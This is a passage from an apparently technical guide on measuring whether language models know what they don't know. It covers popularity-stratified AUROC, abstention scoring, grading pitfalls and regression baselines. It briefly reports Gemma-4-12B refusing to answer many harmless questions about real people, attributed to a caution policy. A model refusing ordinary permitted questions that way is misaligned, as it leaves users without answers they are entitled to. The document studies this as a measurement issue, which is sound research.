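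The number of correct answers per question also needs balancing. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. For example, they asked for one person who had won a certain award between two years, and widened the range of years to admit more winners. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% with one correct answer to 61.7% with six. But its confidence, measured by agreement among repeated answers, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, because the model alternated between correct answers. Mixing questions that have different numbers of correct answers lowers the AUROC and can hide self-knowledge. Question types with exactly one correct answer, such as birthplace, avoid the problem.

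### A Polish dataset in ten levels

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, followed most of these steps to study whether models' activations show how familiar an entity is. The dataset covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each domain, Brzezinka collected candidates from Wikidata that had Polish citizenship or a location in Poland, as well as an article in the Polish Wikipedia. Identifying candidates by QID also excluded disambiguation pages, which only list things that share a name.

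Within each domain, Brzezinka sorted entities into ten popularity levels using 12 months of Polish Wikipedia page views and took 30 from each level, for 300 real entities per domain and 1,200 in all. Another 60 invented names per domain bring the total to 1,440. The prompt is a request in Polish to say in one sentence who the person is or what the place is.

To measure accuracy, Brzezinka used a subset of 240 real entities, six from each level of each domain. Four models each gave five answers per entity, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the 4,800 answers were factually correct. The accuracy of Bielik-11B, a model developed for Polish, rose steadily from 6% in the lowest level to 68% in the highest. PLLuM-12B, which also had extra training on Polish text, reached 43% in the highest level but did poorly in the others. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reached only 16% even in the highest level.

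The levels are well suited to showing how accuracy and familiarity change with popularity, but less suited to testing self-knowledge within a level. The graded subset has only 24 entities per level, and Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240. Most levels therefore have at most one such entity to compare with the rest, and some have none.

The wording of the questions is another limitation. "Who is this person?" mainly tests whether the model recognises someone, so recognition and knowledge of the answer are hard to separate. Specific questions, such as where a writer was born, would test whether the model knows a particular fact about a person it recognises. Asking several questions about each writer would also hold popularity exactly constant, though the questions would need to be similarly difficult.

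### What invented names can test

No training text contains facts about an invented person, so any specific claim about one is made up. Invented names give a baseline of zero exposure and show how readily a model fabricates an answer. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never declined to answer in Brzezinka's test. Google's Gemma-4-12B declined in 246 of 400 answers about invented entities, but also in 533 of 1,200 about real ones.

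A model can also spot an invented name by its form. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, may need more tokens for an unusual name than for a famous one. Brzezinka's earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) used famous, obscure and invented names, and token count alone distinguished famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.68. For the newer dataset, Brzezinka chose grammatically plausible names with token counts similar to those of real ones, then searched Wikipedia to check that nobody had them. This lowered the AUROC of token count to between 0.50 and 0.57 across the domains, under the tokenizers of the smallest and largest Bielik models.

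A simple classifier that saw only short sequences of letters still separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the four models' activations did better, at 0.859 to 0.934, so they probably used more than spelling. But spelling may account for part of their success, and comparing their scores with chance (0.5) would exaggerate how much the models recognised.

A perfect result on this test would not show self-knowledge within a popularity level. Every pair combines a real entity with an invented one, which has no popularity, so recognising names is enough to tell them apart. For example, the probe on Qwen3-14B's activations reached 0.859 although the model knew almost nothing about the real entities. In the earlier study, probes separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly even in the smallest Bielik model. By the stricter of two grading methods, there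 was no athlete among the 42 famous ones for whom that model answered correctly in all five attempts.

Questions about invented names should have a separate score. Adding them to the lowest popularity level as extra wrong answers would raise that level's AUROC just because the model can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

### Grading the answers

PopQA counts a response as correct if it contains any answer listed in Wikidata, but Wikidata's lists are often incomplete. One question asks who produced the film *The Faculty* and gives Robert Rodriguez as the answer, so "Elizabeth Avellan" was marked wrong, although she produced it with him. Such errors lower the AUROC when the model is rightly confident in the missing answer. Wang and colleagues had ten experts correct and complete their answer lists, but they first removed subjects with few page views. Researchers studying obscure entities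 should at least check by hand the answers marked wrong in which the model was most confident.

Accepting a listed answer anywhere in the response causes the opposite error, because a model that names five candidate towns has five chances to be right. Asking for a single short answer prevents this.

Lucky guesses are harder to detect. A researcher can estimate how common they are by grading each answer against the correct answer to a different question, chosen at random from the same type and level. If 8% of birthplace answers match someone else's birthplace, guessing common towns could produce about 8% accuracy. This estimate misses guesses based on the person's name, such as guessing Poland for someone called Kowalski.

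Refusals caused the most serious grading problem in the Polish dataset. The judge labeled answers only as correct or incorrect, and it often marked Gemma's refusals as correct, presumably because a refusal contains no false claim. Brzezinka puts the share at about 88%, but also reports that the judge marked 327 of 543 refusals as correct, which is 60%. Either share is high enough to distort the results. Gemma refused mostly on unfamiliar entities, so the refusals raised its apparent accuracy at the low levels and flattened the accuracy curve. When Gemma did answer, its accuracy rose from 0% at the lowest level to 25% at the highest.

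Counting refusals as correct also affected the measurement of self-knowledge, making a probe for familiarity appear to rank Gemma's right and wrong answers worse than chance (AUROC 0.409). Without the refusals, only 13 of the 149 remaining entities had mostly correct answers, too few for Brzezinka to estimate an AUROC.

A grader should therefore choose between correct, incorrect and abstained. When Brzezinka had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the answers again in this way, it identified almost the same refusals as a search for typical Polish phrases. Phrase lists need checking, however, because in the earlier study a list of six phrases missed both refusals in 2,520 answers and flagged a song title. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares its three-way judges with human labels on 100 answers per stage and counts how often they confuse abstentions with wrong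 answers. The judges receive the correct answer as well as the model's answer, which is especially useful for obscure entities because a judge's knowledge of them may be as limited as the tested model's.

Grading strictness matters too. In Brzezinka's earlier study, the strict judge made no allowance for answers cut off at the length limit, and the software counted any verdict it could not read as incorrect. Under this judge, Bielik-11B was correct in all five attempts for 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A softer judge, which looked for key facts and did not penalize omissions, accepted 33.

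### Forced answers and free abstentions

An abstention doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly. To find out, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use two passes in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. In the first, the model may return "UNANSWERED" instead of an answer. In the second, they repeat only the questions it refused and instruct it always to answer.

Suppose a model is asked to name the mayors of 100 equally obscure villages. It abstains on 40 and gets 30 of the other 60 right. When forced to answer the 40 it skipped, it gets 10 right. Its error rate is 75% on the questions it skipped and 50% on those it chose to answer, so its abstentions contain some information about what it knows. Without the forced answers, the 40% abstention rate could equally reflect a generally cautious model that abstains at random.

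Running the forced pass on every question is better, although it requires more model calls. Otherwise, the answers to the refused questions come from one prompt and the rest from another, and the difference in wording may affect accuracy. The researcher should keep at least three separate records for each question: whether the model abstained when allowed to, whether its forced answer was correct, and its confidence in the forced answer.

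Pan and colleagues count a refusal in the second pass as a wrong answer. That is reasonable if such refusals are rare, but some models may decline for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Gemma refused in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Recording second-pass refusals as a separate category keeps researchers from mistaking that policy for ignorance. These refusals should not receive a confidence of zero either, because they give no answer to rate.

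How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. Pan and colleagues wrote four versions of the first prompt, with increasingly cautious instructions. Each version included ten worked examples, and the model declined to answer in none, one, four or six of them. Using at least two versions helps a researcher see whether a result depends on a particular level of caution.

*I-CALM* (2026) describes a method that needs only one prompt. GPT-4o mini either answers a PopQA question and states its confidence, or says "I don't know" and then gives its best guess with a confidence. Both cases produce an answer to grade. But a model that has just said it doesn't know may state a low confidence to be consistent, so the abstention and the confidence are not independent evidence, a problem that two separate passes avoid.

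### Checklist of faults

| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous names | "Wrong" answers are true of something else with the same name |
| Levels too wide | Within a level, right answers concern entities with more page views than wrong answers do |
| Too few right or wrong answers in a level | Removing two or three questions changes the AUROC noticeably |
| Mixed question types | The AUROC drops when right and wrong answers are compared only within the same type |
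| Guessable questions | One common answer is right for a large share of questions, or accuracy is high even for the most obscure entities |
| Unequal numbers of correct answers | Questions with more correct answers have higher accuracy but less agreement among repeated answers |
| Recognisable invented names | Length or spelling alone separates them from real names |
| Incomplete answer lists | Hand checks find true answers among the most confident "errors" |
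| Cut-off answers or unreadable verdicts | Errors are concentrated among the longest answers, or strict and lenient grading differ sharply |
| Refusals scored as correct | Accuracy is flat across levels but rises with popularity once refusals are removed |
| Abstention due to policy | At the same popularity, the model declines far more often for one type of entity, such as people |
| Forced prompt not working | Many second-pass responses still contain no answer |

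## Scoring confidence and abstention within one popularity level

After grading, every question has a popularity level, a grade and a confidence value. The pooled AUROC uses pairs of answers from all the questions. To hold popularity fixed, a researcher keeps only the pairs in which both answers come from the same popularity level.

### Pairs within levels and between them

Suppose that level k contains R_k right answers and W_k wrong ones, which makes R_k × W_k pairs. Its within-level AUROC, A_k, is the AUROC computed from these pairs alone. To get one figure for the whole question set, the researcher averages the levels, weighted by their numbers of pairs:

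A_within = Σ (R_k × W_k × A_k) / Σ (R_k × W_k)

Pairs that join two different levels have a score as well, A_between. If w is the share of all pairs that lie within a level, the pooled AUROC is a mixture:

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_between

Within-level pairs have little weight in this mixture. With K levels of equal size, w is at most 1/K, so in a set with ten levels, at least 90% of the pairs compare entities from different popularity levels.

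A hypothetical model's confidence could depend only on an entity's popularity level, with 10% confidence on every question about an obscure entity, 50% on every question in the middle level and 90% on every question about a famous entity.

| Level | Questions | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Pairs within the level | AUROC within the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 | 90,000 | 0.5 |
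| Middle | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 0.5 |
| Famous | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 | 90,000 | 0.5 |
| All | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 430,000 | 0.5 |

The 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers make 2,250,000 pairs, of which only 430,000 lie within a level. All of those are ties, so they contribute 215,000. Of the other 1,820,000 pairs, 1,710,000 have the right answer in the more famous level:

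- middle right against obscure wrong: 500 × 900 = 450,000
- famous right against obscure wrong: 900 × 900 = 810,000
- famous right against middle wrong: 900 × 500 = 450,000

The model ranks these correctly and the remaining 110,000 incorrectly. Its pooled AUROC is (1,710,000 + 215,000) / 2,250,000, or 0.856, although it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within any level. For comparison, *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested 15 confidence scores with each of three models on 500 PopQA questions, and the best pooled AUROC was 0.802.

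Suppose the model gains some self-knowledge, so that the AUROC within every level rises to 0.70 while the order between levels stays the same. The within-level pairs then contribute 301,000 instead of 215,000, and the pooled AUROC rises to only 0.894. Even perfect ranking within every level would raise it to only 0.951.

Pooled AUROC can also rank two models in the wrong order. A model whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.70 within popularity levels, but ranks between-level pairs at chance, gets a pooled AUROC of 0.538. That is far lower than the pooled AUROC of the model whose confidence tracks only popularity.

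### The mix of questions

Pooled AUROC depends on how many questions come from each popularity level. If the fame-only model answers 2,400 questions about obscure entities, 300 about entities in the middle level and 300 about famous ones, its pooled AUROC falls from 0.856 to 0.791, even though the model is unchanged and its within-level AUROC is still 0.5.

This matters because studies of popularity choose their mix of popularity levels deliberately. Medical researchers have the same problem when they sample patients by group. In simulations in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, two equally good markers of disease appeared to differ because one followed the sampling groups more closely. A standard significance test then far too often found differences that did not exist. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) studies this problem for language models,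 using published scores from 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 answers.

The within-level average has a milder version of the problem, because the number of pairs in each level depends on accuracy. Suppose two models have AUROCs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 in the obscure, middle and famous levels. One has the accuracies in the table, and its average is 0.61. The other is weaker, with accuracies of 2%, 10% and 50%, so most of its pairs come from the famous level and its average is 0.67. A fair comparison needs the same weights for both models, and each level's score should appear next to the average.

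The formulas also work with finer groups. To compare only questions of the same type, a researcher can treat each combination of popularity level and question type as a separate level. If the set has several questions about each entity, each entity can be its own level, although an entity with five questions gives at most six pairs.

Broader levels leave some popularity differences inside them. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives a useful limit for scores that depend only on the entities in a query. Such a score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 if the two groups it compares contain the same entities in the same proportions. If a share ε of the two distributions does not overlap, it can reach:

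0.5 + ε − ε²/2

So if the page views of right and wrong answers in a level overlap by 90%, a signal based on page views alone could score as high as 0.595. Scoring page views as if they were the model's confidence gives the actual figure. If page views reach 0.55 within a level, a confidence signal that reaches 0.57 is only weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### How many questions a level needs

Leaving out most of the pairs makes the result less certain. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, the typical amount by which chance moves it. They wrote for radiologists, who want to know how well a reader's ratings separate normal from abnormal scans. With right and wrong answers in place of scans, the formula is:

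SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

Q₁ is the probability that two right answers both have higher confidence than one wrong answer, and Q₂ is the probability that one right answer has higher confidence than two wrong ones. The formula approximates them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

If a level has 300 questions about obscure entities and the model answers 30 correctly, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.057 (Q₁ = 0.429, Q₂ = 0.45). The 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71, which includes the chance value of 0.5, so the result is compatible with no self-knowledge.

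| Questions | Right | Wrong | AUROC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obscure level | 30 | 270 | 0.60 | 0.057 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| One middle level | 150 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.033 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| A larger obscure level | 75 | 675 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Three levels of 300, averaged | 450 | 450 | 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

The last row, which assumes accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, shows why the average over levels is the better main result. The average can give a clear result when the separate levels do not. Drawing a conclusion about the obscure level alone would take roughly 750 questions at 10% accuracy. If the true AUROC is 0.60, that many questions give about an 80% chance that the interval excludes 0.5.

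The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the number of answers with the rarer grade, right or wrong. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) treats an AUROC from fewer than about fifty usable cases only as evidence about individual examples. That is a sensible minimum, but the obscure level has well over fifty usable cases and its result is still unclear, because only 30 of its answers are right.

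Random samples leave some popularity levels with very few questions. Chauhan's PopQA sample had 339 questions in the middle group, 115 in the rare group and only 45 about popular entities. If a model answered 80% of those 45 correctly, the AUROC would compare 36 correct answers with only nine wrong ones. Chauhan did not compute AUROCs for these groups, but compared how often the models gave consistent, high-probability answers in each. He calls the results for popular entities only suggestive. With levels this small, choosing the best of 15 scores after seeing the results would also favour a score that did well by chance.

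### Resampling whole entities

The Hanley-McNeil formula can underestimate the standard error when ratings are coarse, such as stated percentages that take only a few values. It also assumes that questions are independent, but questions about the same entity are not. A model that was trained on a guide to a village may answer several questions about it correctly and confidently, so 300 questions about 60 villages usually provide less evidence than one question about each of 300 villages.

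The bootstrap handles this by imitating a repetition of the study. It draws new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. To bootstrap by entity, the researcher should:

1. Draw entities at random from each level until the sample has as many as the level itself. The same entity can come up more than once.
2. Include all the questions about each entity, and repeat them if the entity came up repeatedly.
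3. Calculate the within-level average for this sample.
4. Repeat these steps about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A researcher comparing two confidence signals should calculate both on each sample and record the difference. The signals' separate intervals can overlap even when one signal is reliably better, because both are scored on the same easy and hard questions.

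If a sample has no right answers in some level, that level has no pairs and drops out of the average. When this happens often, the level has too few right answers for a score of its own, whatever the resampling method.

The choice of unit can make a large difference. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) used AUROC to compare how well models identified text from books on either side of a cutoff date, and gives results for both single paragraphs and whole books. The intervals for books were very wide because there were few titles. Similarly, the number of entities limits the evidence for a conclusion about entities, however many questions the researcher asks about each.

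### Scoring abstention

With a free pass and a forced pass, the researcher knows whether the model abstained on each question and whether it would have been right. Within each popularity level, the researcher compares how often the model abstained on questions it would have got wrong with how often it abstained on questions it would have got right. Below are invented results for the same three levels.

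| Level | Abstained when it would have been wrong | Abstained when it would have been right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.50 |
| Middle | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 1.56 |
| Famous | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 2.25 |
| Pooled | 760 of 1,500 (51%) | 290 of 1,500 (19%) | 4.29 |

The odds of abstaining are the number of abstentions divided by the number of answers. At the obscure level, the odds are 540 to 360, or 1.5, for questions the model would have got wrong, and 50 to 50, or 1, for questions it would have got right. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean abstention gave no information about whether the model would have been right.

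The two rates differ by 10 percentage points within each popularity level but by 31 points in the pooled data, because the model abstains more on obscure entities and is also wrong about them more often. The pooled odds ratio of 4.29 therefore greatly exaggerates how well the model recognises its own errors.

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which comes from medical statistics, combines the levels without mixing them. For each level, let a be the number of abstentions on questions the model would have got wrong, b the wrong answers it gave, c the abstentions on questions it would have got right, d the right answers it gave, and n the total. Then:

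OR_MH = Σ (a × d / n) / Σ (b × c / n)

The pooled odds ratio here is (27 + 70 + 16.2) / (18 + 45 + 7.2), or 1.61. This method still works if one of the four numbers in a level is zero, whereas an average of the separate odds ratios can fail. It assumes that the true ratio is similar in all levels, so if the levels clearly differ, the separate ratios are more informative. Bootstrapping by entity gives an interval for the pooled ratio, as it does for the AUROC.

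The AUROC of abstention equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the abstention rate on questions the model would have got wrong and the rate on those it would have got right. In the example it is 0.55 in every level and 0.66 in the pooled data. But it is always close to 0.5 for a model that rarely abstains. If a model abstains on 2% of the questions it would have got wrong and 1% of those it would have got right, its AUROC is 0.505 and its odds ratio is 2.02. It makes sense to report both, because the AUROC describes how much the abstentions achieve overall and the odds ratio describes how well the model chooses which questions to abstain on.

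The table leaves out questions that the model refuses even in the forced pass, so the researcher should report their number for each level.

### Why calibration answers a different question

The fame-only model in the first example is perfectly calibrated. It states 10%, 50% and 90% confidence at the popularity levels where it is right 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Its calibration error is zero in every level, but its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within a level.

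A model can also rank its right answers above its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that in the obscure level a model states 90% confidence in all 100 right answers and 80% in all 900 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but it is far too confident. The usual measure of calibration error, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it, sorts answers into confidence ranges of equal width, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each range. This model's calibration error would be 0.73.

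Self-knowledge within a popularity level concerns only the order of the confidence values. It therefore does not matter that models often state percentages on a distorted scale, or that agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives these two reasons for using AUROC instead of calibration error.

Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to convert a model's confidence into a better estimate of correctness, but the AUROC rose only from 0.839 to 0.840. When they also gave the network a measure of popularity, it rose to 0.877. Popularity therefore improved the ranking of the answers, which rescaling confidence could not do. But these scores pool all popularity levels, so the improvement may come mostly from pairs of answers about entities that differ in popularity.

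Calibration within each level is still worth reporting to people who will use the confidence values. A model can be well calibrated overall because its overconfidence about obscure entities and underconfidence about famous ones cancel out, but someone who asks only about obscure villages would get overconfident answers.

### Low scores at the extremes

AUROC tends to be lower in the most obscure and most famous levels, even for a model with excellent self-knowledge. In an obscure level, the model may have almost no chance of answering any question correctly, so there is little difference between questions for its confidence to track.

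Suppose that each question has its own probability of a correct answer and that the model's confidence equals this probability exactly. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the AUROC is 0.83. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, it is only 0.69, even though confidence still matches probability exactly. Random noise in the confidence values also lowers the AUROC more in the narrower range. A model with the same average accuracy of 10% could still score 1 if its probability of a correct answer were 100% on a tenth of the questions and 0 on the rest. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* makes a similar point about medicine, where a marker's apparent ability to separate patients can vary between studies because its values are distributed differently.

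Ties also lower the score. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 80% of its right answers about famous entities and in 80% of its wrong ones. Then 64% of the pairs are ties, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.68 even if the model ranks every other pair correctly. The answer probabilities may still differ where the stated percentages are the same.

Grading errors do the most harm where one grade is rare. Suppose the famous level has 100 answers marked wrong, but 40 of them are correct answers missing from the answer list. If the model's AUROC on the 60 real errors is 0.85, the measured AUROC falls to about 0.71, because the model is as confident in those 40 answers as in the ones marked right. Lucky guesses have a similar effect in the obscure level, where right answers are rare.

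A lower AUROC at one end of the popularity range is therefore weak evidence that self-knowledge is worse there. Comparing two signals on the same questions within one level is safer, since the same difficulties affect both.

Other measures don't solve the problem. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* notes that researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one grade is much rarer than the other. With right answers as the target, an uninformative signal scores about 0.10 on that measure in the obscure level and 0.90 in the famous one. This makes scores hard to compare across levels, whereas an uninformative signal always scores 0.5 on the AUROC.

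*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the M-ratio, which psychologists use, as a way to separate the quality of confidence judgments from ability at the task. It divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of task performance on the same scale. The standard version is for tasks with two possible responses, so it cannot be applied directly to open questions such as who a village's mayor is. It also does not control for popularity, so confidence that follows fame would raise it when questions about famous and obscure entities are pooled.

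### Published scores by popularity

*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROCs for two groups of PopQA questions, 452 about entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 459 about less popular entities. The two models tested, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, are now old.

One of their signals is semantic entropy, which they calculate by asking a question five times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring the spread of answers across the groups. In the method Feng and colleagues propose, five copies of the model start from different questions that require the same fact, then compare answers over several rounds. The signal is the spread of their final answers.

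| Model | Signal | Popular entities | Less popular entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | P(True) | 0.686 | 0.660 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Semantic entropy | 0.693 | 0.887 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Discussion among copies | 0.725 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3 70B | P(True) | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3 70B | Semantic entropy | 0.624 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3 70B | Discussion among copies | 0.651 | 0.753 |

All of these scores are above 0.5, so the signals still carry some information about correctness after a rough division by popularity. The two signals based on agreement do better on less popular entities, and for Claude the gap of about 0.2 is too large to be plausibly due to chance with this many questions. P(True) doesn't show this pattern, so whether self-knowledge seems to improve or decline with popularity can depend on which signal is used.

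The higher scores for less popular entities may still come largely from popularity. That group ranges from rarely viewed places to entities with nearly 10,000 page views a month, so a signal that tracks popularity could still score well within it. The popular group may also have more tied scores, because five answers can produce only seven different values of semantic entropy, and on easy questions all five will often agree. Feng and colleagues don't report intervals or the AUROC of page views within each group, which would help separate these explanations.

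A more recent result looks more even across popularity levels. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B to estimate the uncertainty of each claim in an answer. For biographies, they report AUROCs for three levels of monthly page views:

| Page views per month | Biographies | Claims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 |
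| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 |
| Less than 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 |

These AUROC figures measure how well the probe predicts that the model will contradict itself, not how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones. To label a claim, the researchers sampled 20 more responses from the same model. Another model classified each response as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not mentioning it. The label is the share of contradictions among the responses that supported or contradicted the claim, and a claim counts as uncertain if this share is at least half. The labels use no outside source, so a false claim that the model repeats every time counts as certain.

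Human annotators judged the truth of 2,000 claims, and their verdicts matched the labels in 89.4% of cases. But 22.3% of the claims labeled highly uncertain were correct. The match could be worse for obscure people, because a model may repeat the same plausible guess about them. Chauhan suggests that this happens in PopQA, where a model that does not know an obscure person's occupation sometimes repeats "politician" confidently.

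The test set also differs from ordinary use because Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues balanced it by uncertainty, so that the average uncertainty label is about 0.3 at every level of popularity. In the unbalanced training data, the average was 0.48 for obscure people and 0.16 for famous ones. Balancing gives each level a useful mix of certain and uncertain claims, but the scores come from a selected set of biographies.

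The drop from 0.953 to 0.937 could easily be chance. If about 30% of the claims count as uncertain, as the average label suggests, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.011 for this difference of 0.016. The true standard error is probably larger, because the formula assumes independent claims and the 1,416 claims about obscure people come from only 64 biographies.

The human verdicts could be used to test correctness by popularity directly, but the test would probably be imprecise. If the annotated claims were distributed like those in the test set, only about 90 of the 2,000 would be about obscure people. At the overall error rate of 18.6%, about 17 of those would be wrong.

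## Adjusting for popularity by regression

Dividing questions into narrower popularity levels reduces the differences in popularity within each level but leaves fewer right and wrong answers to compare. Regression is another way to hold popularity fixed. The researcher uses the whole question set to estimate how the chance of a right answer changes with popularity, then checks whether adding the model's confidence improves the prediction.

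### The model and its test

Logistic regression predicts the probability of one of two outcomes, in this case a right answer. The researcher fits two versions to the same questions:

Baseline: log[p / (1 − p)] = a_type + f(log(1 + views))

With confidence: log[p / (1 − p)] = a_type + f(log(1 + views)) + b × confidence

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and a_type is a separate constant for each type of question, such as birthplace or occupation. The curve f describes how accuracy changes with popularity. It is usually a spline, which joins a few short curved pieces smoothly. Adding 1 to the page views keeps entities with no views in the analysis. The coefficient b describes how confidence relates to accuracy after adjusting for popularity and question type. With those two held fixed, a one-unit increase in confidence multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(b).

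A likelihood-ratio test compares the two versions. The log-likelihood of a fitted model is the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to the actual grades. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If confidence adds nothing, the statistic will exceed 3.84 by chance in about 5% of studies.

A logistic regression can also use a separate constant for each popularity level instead of the curve. Fitted to the invented abstention results in the previous section, this model gives an odds ratio of 1.62, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel figure of 1.61. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 21, and a larger value would occur by chance alone about five times in a million.

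With thousands of questions, even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant, so the researcher should also fit both versions on part of the data and compare their log loss on the rest. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual grade. Predicting 50% for every question gives a log loss of 0.693. If the questions are split equally among three popularity levels with accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, popularity alone lowers it to 0.448. Adding confidence has to lower it further to show a signal beyond popularity.

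Held-out AUROC is easier to interpret but less sensitive. Most of the pairs it compares contain questions of different popularity, and the baseline already ranks many of these correctly. A gain of 0.02 or 0.03 over a strong baseline can therefore reflect a useful signal among questions of similar popularity.

### When regression works better than levels

Regression needs fewer questions than grouping by popularity level when there are several things to control. Grouping PopQA by relationship type and popularity level would create 160 groups, but a regression with 16 constants and a four-coefficient popularity curve has only 20 quantities to estimate before adding the model's confidence. The researcher can also add a second measure of popularity, or the popularity of the answer, without dividing the questions again.

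Regression also uses each entity's exact popularity. When entities are grouped into five popularity levels, a signal that only copies popularity can still score 0.55 to 0.59 within a level, but it adds nothing to a regression that fits the right curve for popularity.

Using levels requires no assumption about the shape of that curve, and a reader can see the raw result in each one. The two methods also combine well. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on blurred images, includes a regression with a separate constant for each range of blur. A confidence signal taken from the model's raw output scores still predicts correctness within those ranges, with an odds ratio of 1.41. A researcher studying popularity could do the same with ten levels and add a curve for the differences inside them.

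### How regression can mislead

If the regression fits the wrong curve to popularity, confidence can seem to predict accuracy beyond popularity when it does not. Take the fame-only model again, whose confidence of 10%, 50% and 90% matches its accuracy at three popularity levels of 1,000 questions each. Suppose the entities at those levels have 100, 1,000 and 10,000 page views a month. If the researcher enters raw page views as a linear term, the best fit predicts accuracies of about 26%, 32% and 92%. Adding confidence corrects these errors, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 297.

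With the logarithm of page views, the baseline fits all three accuracies exactly. Confidence then duplicates a variable already in the model, and the software cannot estimate b. Real data rarely fit this well, so the curve should be flexible. A plot of actual against predicted accuracy across the popularity range shows whether the curve fits.

The curve may also need to differ by question type, since accuracy on some types, such as PopQA's questions about countries, hardly depends on popularity. A single curve would be wrong for most types, and some of confidence's apparent predictive value could come from correcting those errors.

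Repeated entities make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the extreme case where a study enters every question five times, the test statistic becomes five times as large, so a result of 2, with a p-value of 0.16, turns into 10, with a p-value of 0.002. Different questions about one village can overstate the evidence in the same way, even though they are not exact copies. Resampling whole entities gives a more reliable interval for b. In the held-out comparison, all questions about an entity should be on the same side of the split.

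A single b also assumes that confidence is equally informative at every popularity. If confidence separates right from wrong answers well for obscure entities but badly for famous ones, b will fall somewhere in between and describe neither group. Adding the product of confidence and log popularity to the regression tests for this. A straight line may also fit stated percentages poorly, since the step from 90% to 99% can matter more than the step from 40% to 49%. Fitting a curve for confidence solves this, but the test must then allow for the extra coefficients.

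Strongly related predictors can make the results unstable. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, one regression for Gemini 3 Flash could not produce an estimate because the controls overlapped too much. In another regression for the same model, the coefficient was not significant under the usual test, which divides it by its standard error, but the likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁷. These tests normally agree in large samples, so when they differ this much, the researcher should find out why before relying on either.

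### The popularity-only baseline

The first of the two regressions is nearly a popularity-only baseline, though it also includes the question type. Its score should be reported beside every result about self-knowledge. An AUROC of 0.80 for confidence means little if page views alone reach 0.79 on the same questions. The baseline should have the same training data and as flexible a fit as the signal it is compared with.

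Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) were early to include a popularity baseline, in *Attention Satisfies*. They used a probe to predict the factual errors of Meta's Llama 2 models from only the attention paid to the entity in the question. Attention weights control how much each token draws on earlier ones. They compared the probe with the probability of the answer and, on the four question sets they built from Wikidata, with the entity's number of sitelinks.

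One of these sets asked for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 18% correctly.

| Predictor | AUROC | Errors in the 20% of answers rated safest | Errors in the 20% rated riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitelinks | 0.74 | 56% | 92% |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 46% | 96% |
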